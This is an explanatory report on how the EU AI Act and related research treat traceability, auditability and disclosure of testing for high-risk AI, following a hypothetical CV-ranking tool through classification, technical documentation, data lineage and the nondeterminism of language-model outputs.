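# Traceability, auditability and disclosure of testing methods as legal duties for high-risk AI

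## What traceability, auditability and disclosure of testing mean

Lawmakers have begun to require organisations that build or use artificial intelligence for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and lending, to make their systems traceable and auditable and to disclose how they test them. The main such law is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of these duties to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, a passage from the Act's preamble, explains that authorities can trace a high-risk system and check that it meets the law only if they have comprehensible information on how its makers developed it and how it performs over its lifetime. Organisations should therefore keep records and technical documentation, and the system should be able to log events automatically.

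A system is traceable when someone can use records to follow an output, or a change to the system, back to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. It is auditable when someone other than the builder can check claims about it against evidence and reach a reasoned finding. An organisation discloses its testing methods when it tells a named audience what it tested, on what data, by what procedure and measure, and with what result.

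EU documents do not always separate these terms this way. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, notes that the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI counted traceability as part of transparency. So when an EU text mentions "transparency", it may well mean record-keeping. The same group put auditability under accountability, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the passage.

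Suppose an employer that receives 20,000 job applications a year buys a tool that scores each CV against the job advert and ranks the applicants. The tool's vendor licensed a large language model from an AI company, trained it further on old applications that recruiters had graded, and wrote the instructions and settings the model uses to score CVs. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The tool ranks an applicant for a bookkeeping post 212th out of 260, and the applicant complains.

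To answer her, somebody has to know which version of the model scored her CV, under which instructions, and who had approved them. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a similar case in which a bank adapts a bought-in model to answer mortgage questions and a customer follows unsuitable advice. They find that in many current deployments the relevant facts are scattered across experiment trackers, software build logs, configuration files and email threads. They propose an audit trail, a dated record that nobody can alter without detection and that includes approvals and waivers alongside the technical events.

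### How each can exist without the others

A company can keep excellent records without outsiders being able to see them. In a lawsuit over a Tesla crash, the company maintained that it could not find the data on the collision. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who opened a forensic copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot unit, the computer behind its driver-assistance system. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the collision snapshot moments after the crash, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). In the Post's story, as carried by The Spokesman-Review, the plaintiffs describe a prolonged battle over that data.

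A system can also be audited without being traceable. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, which Verma and colleagues recount, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. They needed only photographs and the programs' answers, not records. Their finding was sound, but they could not tell from it which training data or decision at IBM had produced the gap.

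Publishing a system's code does not necessarily let outsiders explain its decisions. The social network X has voluntarily published much of the code that picks posts for its users' timelines. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces each decision back from the finished timeline through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines. It reports 13 dead-ends, where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. Bekavac and Mayer could inspect some components in full, such as the formula that scales an account's reputation score to a range of 0 to 100. For others, they could see the logic but not the values in use. For example, the code lowers the weight of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, which X may override in production. Where the code calls X's language model, Grok, to annotate a post, they could see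 the call and the kind of signal it returns, but not how Grok produces that signal. They found only the name of an internal list of "evergreen" content. Most of the components that filter and rank posts are visible to outsiders only as a call or a name. An auditor can therefore check many statements about X's code and still be unable to say why a particular post appeared at the top of a user's timeline.

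Companies can publish test results without keeping records of the tests or giving anyone access to check them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, as Healthcare Dive reported. (A hallucination is a statement that the software makes up.) The two figures are equal, and a hospital could not learn from them how "critical" differs from "severe" or how the hallucinations were counted. The attorney general of Texas called the metrics "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. Under the settlement, the company must either disclose what any metric in its advertising means and how it was calculated, or retain an independent auditor, according to the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI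 Settlement* (2024).

A score like this, on its own, is only partial disclosure. Even a full account of the method would not have let a hospital rerun the test or trace a faulty note to its cause. The settlement's second option has a different weakness, because the hospital has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable with little of either, although both help. The vendor of the CV tool might show its files only to an inspector bound by confidentiality, and be unable to explain why the bookkeeper came 212th. The inspector could still establish whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

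Accountability, by contrast, is a relation between people or institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens included them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to avoid excluding bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but do obtain redress.

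By this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because information can be published without being submitted to any particular forum. If the vendor posts a test report on its website, nobody in particular has to read it, and nobody can make the vendor answer questions about it. A public authority that can demand the vendor's files and impose fines is a forum in Bovens's sense. The employer can also be one if its contract lets it question the vendor and withhold payment.

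A Dutch case includes nearly all of these parts. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple algorithm to choose which students to check for fraud. It scored them on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. After concerns arose about its fairness, DUO gave the data and documentation to outside auditors, who found that the algorithm indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. According to Verma and colleagues, the responsible minister apologised in 2024 and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The case had records, access for auditors and consequences, but only after eleven years of use. The algorithm was also easy to audit because it was a rule with three factors that anyone can read.

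### From ledgers to learned models

The ideas are much older than computers. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces the word "accountability" to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, for entry in the Domesday Books. Bookkeepers later developed the audit trail, the chain of documents linking a total in the accounts to the invoices and vouchers behind it. Computers put that chain at risk. An early IBM manual, *In Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail*, warns that posting new data to a machine's memory automatically erases the old. The US tax authority, the IRS, responded with rules for computerised accounts that go back to 1964. Its *Rev. Proc. 86-19* (1986) updates a procedure from that year. One version of the record-keeping guidelines, reproduced in Tax Notes, requires that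 an inspector be able to trace any transaction back to its original source or forward to a final total.

Both directions of tracing matter for the CV tool. The vendor can trace the bookkeeper's rank back to what produced it, and can trace a batch of wrongly graded training examples forward to every ranking made by a model trained on them.

Software engineers adopted the term. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which a relationship can be established between items such as a requirement, a component and a test. A technical report on configuration management defines it more demandingly, as the degree to which each element of a software product establishes its reason for existing. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which quotes both definitions, argues that they already point towards justification, but that none of the instruments in the record it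 examined evaluates that justification. A record may prove that a manager approved a new version of the CV tool on 3 March without showing whether she had a good reason to.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to remedy unfair automated decisions. Many legal scholars had treated transparency, above all the publication of source code, as the remedy. But most people cannot read source code, experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do, and a person who has read the published rule may still wonder whether anyone applied it to her. The paper proposes designing systems so that an overseer can verify afterwards that the operator fixed the rules in advance and applied them consistently in each case, a condition it calls procedural regularity. With a cryptographic commitment, one of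 the proposed tools, the operator publishes a kind of digital seal on the rule before using it, and can later open the seal to prove that the rule did not change. The paper works through the example of the lottery by which the US State Department allots diversity visas. It concedes that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one.

In the same article, Kroll and colleagues observed that the source code of a learned model exposes only the method of learning and not the rule that came out of the data, which makes such models harder to oversee than ordinary software. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rule. If the CV tool were such a program, its code might contain a line that takes off ten points for a gap of more than a year between jobs, and the version history would name the programmer who added it. A language model has no such line. Training starts with a very large set of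 numbers, called weights, runs many examples through the model, and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. Any effect a job gap has on a score is spread across those weights, together with everything else that affects the score. Because the vendor cannot point to an instruction that produced a ranking, tracing the ranking requires it to preserve the things that shaped the weights and the conditions under which the model ran.

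*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that people can meaningfully inspect an AI system without understanding every weight. People chose the system's purpose and decided that it was fit for that purpose, and an overseer can demand the reasons and tests behind both decisions. Kroll attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects, and he considers it malpractice for them to deploy a learned model without checking what it captures. He also warns that explanations for single outputs risk becoming "just-so" stories. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) turns this position into a requirement that records establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose.

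This seems right about the choices the vendor of the CV tool made itself. It is less clear what the vendor can document about a base model it only licenses. Kroll and colleagues gave part of the answer in 2017, noting that deploying a hard-to-interpret system is itself a design decision. So the vendor can be made to defend its choice of model, but it cannot hand over training data it never received. Verma and colleagues single out proprietary language models because outside auditors usually cannot see the training data and must work under the owner's access restrictions.

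They list many requirements for auditability. An auditor needs documentation, data with a traceable origin, access to logs and to information about the model, and a standard set in advance for judging all of it. Auditors must be competent and independent, and they must declare conflicts of interest. They also need protection from lawsuits and the legal power to see proprietary information. Verma and colleagues find that existing rules give auditors too little protection from lawsuits.

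Three companies hold the evidence for the CV tool. The employer has the applications and its recruiters' final decisions. The vendor has the instructions, the settings, the graded examples and its own test results. The AI company has the original training data and may refuse to show it to the other two. Ojewale and colleagues accept that no single organisation controls the whole chain, and ask for an audit trail that works with partial information. At a minimum, the vendor would record the exact name and version of the model it licensed, how it obtained the model, what restrictions came with it, and who approved its use.

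## Working out which duties apply under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's classification of the CV tool determines which records its vendor must keep and who may check them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, requires a notice from certain others, such as chatbots, and imposes almost no duties on the rest. General-purpose models, like the language model inside the CV tool, come under separate rules. Providers classify their own systems, and no authority approves the result in advance.

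The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and Council, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties, narrowed the definition of a safety component and shortened one kind of entry in a public register.

A provider first has to determine whether its product is an AI system. The amended Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The CV tool fits this definition because a trained model calculates each score. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote by hand. The three-factor algorithm that DUO used to select students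 for fraud checks may therefore fall outside the Act, despite the discrimination it caused. A provider outside the EU, such as a vendor in Boston, comes under the Act if it sells the tool in the EU or if someone uses the tool's rankings there.

### Banned practices and high-risk systems

The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent. The CV tool does none of these. The vendor would probably break the ban on emotion recognition if it added a video interview that rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. That ban doesn't cover guessing enthusiasm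 from the wording of a cover letter, because the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

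Under the Omnibus, a feature that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only reduces a lift's running costs is therefore excluded, unlike software that decides when the lift's doors may open. The European Parliament and Council also exempted machinery from the Act's direct application and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that duties under the AI Act can be reduced or removed. Until then, medical device makers cannot be sure which of the Act's duties will apply to them in full.

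A CV tool is not such a product, so the vendor next checks the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as described in its sales material, instructions and technical documentation. A statement in the manual that the tool is unsuitable for hiring would therefore not exclude it from Annex III if the vendor's brochure advertised it for shortlisting candidates.

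The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only if they fall within the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as a use already listed. It must weigh several factors, including how much people depend on the outcome and how much power the deployer has over them.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) ties this to four conditions, and on a literal reading any one of them is enough:

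- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common layout.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the grammar of a rejection letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that flags a department whose grades have become harsher since last year.
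- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

"Preparatory task" is the most open to interpretation of these phrases. The vendor might argue that a ranking merely prepares the recruiter's own assessment. But if recruiters read only the first 30 of 260 applications, the bookkeeper in 212th place is rejected unread, and the ranking has materially influenced the outcome.

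The CV tool is high-risk however that argument is settled, because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes the term from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring a bookkeeper's CV against a job advert is profiling, so the vendor can't claim the exemption, however carefully recruiters review the rankings. The program that flags harsh grading would also lose its exemption if it compared individual recruiters, because it would then be evaluating their work.

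A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, and must give the assessment to national authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council called this registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. To reduce costs, however, they removed two items from the entry: a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk (Annex VIII, section B, point 7) and a list of the Member States where the system was available (point 9). The entry still gives the provider's name, the system's trade name, purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that the provider relies on.

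If a rival vendor registers a "CV pre-sorting assistant" as a preparatory task, a journalist will be able to find the entry and see which condition the vendor invoked. The entry won't show why the vendor thought the condition was met, or whether employers in her country can buy the product. An authority can still demand the reasons. Leaving a summary of them out of the entry seems to lose more than it saves. The provider has to write the assessment anyway, so publishing a summary would have taken little extra work, and the summary was the part of the entry that an outsider could most easily have contested.

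Providers with borderline systems should have had guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue them by then, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not this deadline. In July, five months after the deadline, the legislators cited late guidance as one reason for the postponement, though they did not mention the classification guidelines in particular. Even with guidelines, a provider that claims the exemption risks being wrong, because guidelines do not bind the courts.

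### Notices and general-purpose models

Article 50 requires notices for certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

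If the vendor of the CV tool added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the vendor would have to provide this notice as well as meet its high-risk duties. A company that sold only the chatbot, with no part in judging applicants, would just have to provide the notice.

The Act requires no records, audits or test reports for systems outside all these classes, such as spam filters. Their providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

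The Act regulates general-purpose models by what they can do rather than by the risks of a particular use, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The AI company that licensed its language model to the vendor therefore has the same duties whatever its customers build. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

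Each class owes the following on records, audits and tests.

| Class | Records | Audit | Disclosure of tests | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | None, since nobody may sell or use it | None | None | 2 February 2025; ninth ban 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk by use (Annex III) | Technical documentation, logs, quality management system | Provider's own assessment, or a notified body for some biometric systems; inspection by authorities | Results to authorities in the technical documentation; accuracy figures to deployers | 2 December 2027 |
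| High-risk by product (Annex I, except machinery and other products with their own AI rules) | As for Annex III | Assessment under the product's own safety law; inspection by authorities | As for Annex III | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed use, exempt under Article 6(3) | Written self-assessment | Authorities may demand the self-assessment | None; short register entry | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50 notice only | None specified | General supervision by authorities | None | 2 August 2026 |
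| Everything else | None | None | None | – |
| General-purpose model | Documentation of training and testing | Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model | Results to the Commission on request; more for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

### How provider and deployer divide the duties

The Act places most of the duties for the CV tool on the vendor. The vendor must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its training data, prepare the technical documentation, build in logging, write instructions for the employer and assess the tool before sale. After sale, it must monitor how the tool performs. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs it controls. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

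Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. A town hall that bought the CV tool would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse the relevant parts of any impact assessment they have already made under data protection law.

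An employer can also become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer whose recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them may well have given the chatbot such a purpose, and would then owe the vendor's duties without having the vendor's files.

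The European Parliament and Council tried to ease that position by requiring the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted access for testing. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An AI company can say this in its terms of use, and the employer would then have to document a system that it has no right to examine. The practical course for most employers is to keep recruiters from using general chatbots this way.

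### The postponed dates

The duties for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for products under Annex I were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council explained that the standards and guidance meant to help providers comply were late, and that Member States were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for assessing systems. They argued that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate does not show how much of that cost comes from missing standards.

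The legislators' argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Without a standard, the vendor has trouble knowing how much testing for bias is enough. But an employer needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her CV, and a provider needs none to write down why it considers its system exempt. The legislators postponed these last two duties too, because they delayed nearly all of the three sections of the Act that contain the duties.

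They also said their changes ease compliance without reducing protection. That is hard to accept for a job applicant ranked by an AI system in early 2027. Data protection and discrimination law still cover her, but the European Commission considers existing law insufficient for the problems AI systems bring, and gives hiring as an example. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

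The delay matters more because the high-risk duties apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that the sale date of the first unit counts for all later units of the same design. If the vendor sells the CV tool to one private employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others for years without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

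How long the vendor could rely on this depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A tool sold before the date never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to it. Replacing the language model with a newer one would probably qualify, and the vendor may have little choice but to do so once the AI company withdraws the old version.

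Until then, the rule gives the vendor a reason to delay improvements, including fixes for bias. If an authority asked the vendor to prove that the design had not changed since 2027, it would need a version history, which the rule exempts it from keeping.

### Harmonised standards

The Act states many requirements in broad terms. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and the risk that remains after all precautions must be acceptable. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into procedures that an engineer can follow. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.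 A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance by its own means.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By late October 2026, one standard had reached the Official Journal and the rest were still in development.

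That standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system, the set of internal procedures that Article 17 of the Act requires. The standards bodies announced its publication at the end of July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A vendor that follows it can show that it has orderly procedures for developing, documenting and changing the CV tool, but those procedures don't show whether the tool ranks women fairly. The announcement's claim that "This standard changes everything" is therefore too strong. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come, and the new application dates hold whether or not they are ready. If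 they are not, the Commission can adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

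The development of these standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for the CV tool because a standard on bias testing would in practice determine how much unequal treatment a vendor could leave in its product and still comply.

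### Fines

Mills reports that banned practices carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of the main high-risk duties and the Article 50 notices carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The Omnibus left these amounts unchanged.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the CV tool's vendor has 120 employees and a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000, or 3% of its turnover, for selling the tool without technical documentation. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million for the same breach. The European Parliament and Council extended the lower limit to companies somewhat above the small-business threshold, except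 for fines over banned practices.

They also allowed fines for an original provider that refuses to give a new provider the help it owes, and for a supplier that fails to agree in writing what information and access it will give. The AI company behind the CV tool therefore has a financial reason to negotiate with the vendor.

National authorities would fine the vendor, because it built its tool on another company's model. If the AI company sold its own CV tool, the Commission's AI Office would usually be in charge. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies with its orders. The Commission can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

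An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. But failing to register an exempt system is not on the list of breaches subject to the Act's 3% ceiling on fines, so for most systems each Member State sets the penalty.

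## Recording how the system was built

The vendor of the CV tool must draw up technical documentation before selling the tool and keep it up to date afterwards. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of this documentation.

The file opens with a general description: the tool's purpose and version, how that version relates to earlier ones, the software and hardware it needs, and the instructions for the employer. It then describes how the vendor developed the tool, including how the vendor used, integrated or modified any pre-trained model from another company.

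### Design, data and oversight

The vendor has to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms. For the CV tool, a few pages might be enough to explain that the software extracts the text of a CV, combines it with the job advert and a set of scoring instructions, sends all of this to the language model, and sorts applicants by the scores that come back. The vendor does not have to explain what each weight in the model does.

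The file must also give the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and state what the system optimises for. The vendor trained the tool to reproduce grades that recruiters had given to old applications, so the tool will tend to copy the recruiters' prejudices too. Once the vendor has recorded this choice, an inspector can ask why it didn't train the tool to predict, say, how well people performed after being hired.

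Annex IV also requires documentation of the "relevance of the different parameters". DUO could easily have supplied this for its three-factor algorithm. The vendor of the CV tool cannot read from the model's weights how much a gap between jobs counts, so it would have to estimate the effect by testing. Annex IV requires the information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which gives the vendor some room to argue about what it must provide.

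The vendor writes a datasheet covering where the training data came from, how the vendor selected and cleaned it, and how people labelled it. The CV tool's datasheet might record that 40,000 applications came from six employers between 2019 and 2025, and that 15 recruiters graded them from A to D under written guidelines. An inspector who knows that all six employers were banks can ask how well the tool ranks applicants for jobs outside banking, such as nursing.

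Annex IV requires a description of the data, not the data itself, and in one case the Act requires the provider to delete the data. Under the Omnibus, a provider may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, if it has no other way to find and correct bias. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data, and that record remains after the data is deleted.

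The vendor must also assess what human oversight the tool needs, including technical measures that help recruiters interpret its output. The file also covers cybersecurity, risk management, the changes the vendor has made or plans to make, the standards it followed, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It includes signed test reports.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) classes documentation and traceability as "controls", which establish who did what, and distinguishes them from tests, which provide evidence of how a system behaves. A system can therefore have complete, accurate documentation and still work badly.

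### Who keeps the file

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file, the records of its quality management system and its signed declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Banks and other regulated financial firms store the file with the records they already keep under financial services law.

A small vendor may not last that long. The Act leaves each Member State to decide how authorities can still get the file if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. In its non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a start-up that sells a system for choosing which employees to promote. The start-up keeps its documentation in an internal wiki that saves every version, backs the wiki up to cloud storage, and deposits the access details with a notary for ten years. This is cheap,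 but it works only while somebody pays for the storage.

Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, and required notified bodies to accept the form. The CV tool's vendor, with 120 employees, qualifies. The form still has to cover every element of Annex IV, so the vendor can write less but must keep the same records. The Commission has to design the form, but the amended Article 11 sets no deadline.

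### Lineage

A vendor could fill in every heading of Annex IV without knowing which data produced the model that scored the bookkeeper. To trace the model back to its data, the vendor needs lineage, a chain of records in which each item has a unique identifier and points to the items it came from.

Engineers identify a file by its fingerprint, a short string computed from the file's entire contents. If anyone changes a single grade in a file of training data, the fingerprint changes. Version-control software similarly gives each saved set of code changes, called a commit, an identifier that anyone can use to recover the exact code. Each training run gets a number, and its record lists everything that went into the run.

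For the bookkeeper's score, the chain might look like this.

| Record | Identifier | Leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for her score | Application number and time | Release 4.2 |
| Release 4.2 | Release number | Model M-17, scoring instructions I-31, settings, the manager's approval of 3 March |
| Model M-17 | Fingerprint of the weights | Training run T-93 |
| Training run T-93 | Run number | Data set D-12, a code commit, the exact version of the base model, training settings |
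| Data set D-12 | Fingerprint of the file | Six employers, grading guidelines, the recruiters who graded, the cleaning program |

Suppose the record of run T-93 identified the data by the file name "grades_latest" instead of its fingerprint. In February the vendor discovered that one recruiter had marked down everyone with a career gap. An employee corrected the grades and saved the file under the same name. The vendor also trained M-17 that month, and staff have edited the file several times since.

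The bookkeeper, who spent two years caring for her father, now asks whether the gap counted against her. The vendor can trace her score back to release 4.2, M-17 and run T-93, but the file name recorded for that run has been used for several different files. Although every other record is in order, the vendor cannot tell whether M-17 learned from the faulty grades or the corrected ones. It also cannot trace forwards to tell employers which rankings to review.

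If a backup of the faulty file is found, the vendor could train one model on the faulty grades and another on the corrected ones, and see which behaves like M-17. Even that might not show which set M-17 was trained on, because two training runs with the same recorded inputs can produce different models.

### Why the same inputs can give different results

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A random number generator produces these choices from a starting number called the seed. A vendor that records the seed can repeat the choices, but the seed does not control how the computer rounds numbers.

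Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. In this format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the sum down to 1, then adds 0.0027 and rounds down to 1 again.

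Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, split long sums into parts and add the parts together. How they split a sum can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and their other workload. In training, each adjustment of the weights builds on the previous one, so small differences can accumulate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier research that found such problems in training, and also describes them in finished models.

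A finished model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even when the software always picks the most probable token, rounding can change which of two close candidates it picks. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

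Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Results varied most for a model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by some 9,000 tokens. For two models that answer directly, the standard deviation in accuracy on the same test was below 2 points. Using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation in accuracy for all four models. The models were small and were tested on mathematics and programming, so the figures do not transfer directly to screening CVs, but they suggest that results will be harder to reproduce from a tool whose model reasons at length about each applicant than from one that returns a score straight away.

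An employer can also get different results on the same hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a graphics processor gave identical results when it repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times. The lab's explanation for the differences, quoted by Willison (2025), is that the batch size varies with the server's load. The bookkeeper's score could thus depend on how many other people's requests reached the server at the same time.

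The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects them. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with standard software and one answer with the lab's version, which ran somewhat slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, added the method to it. A vendor with its own servers can therefore make its results repeatable, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the supplier offers.

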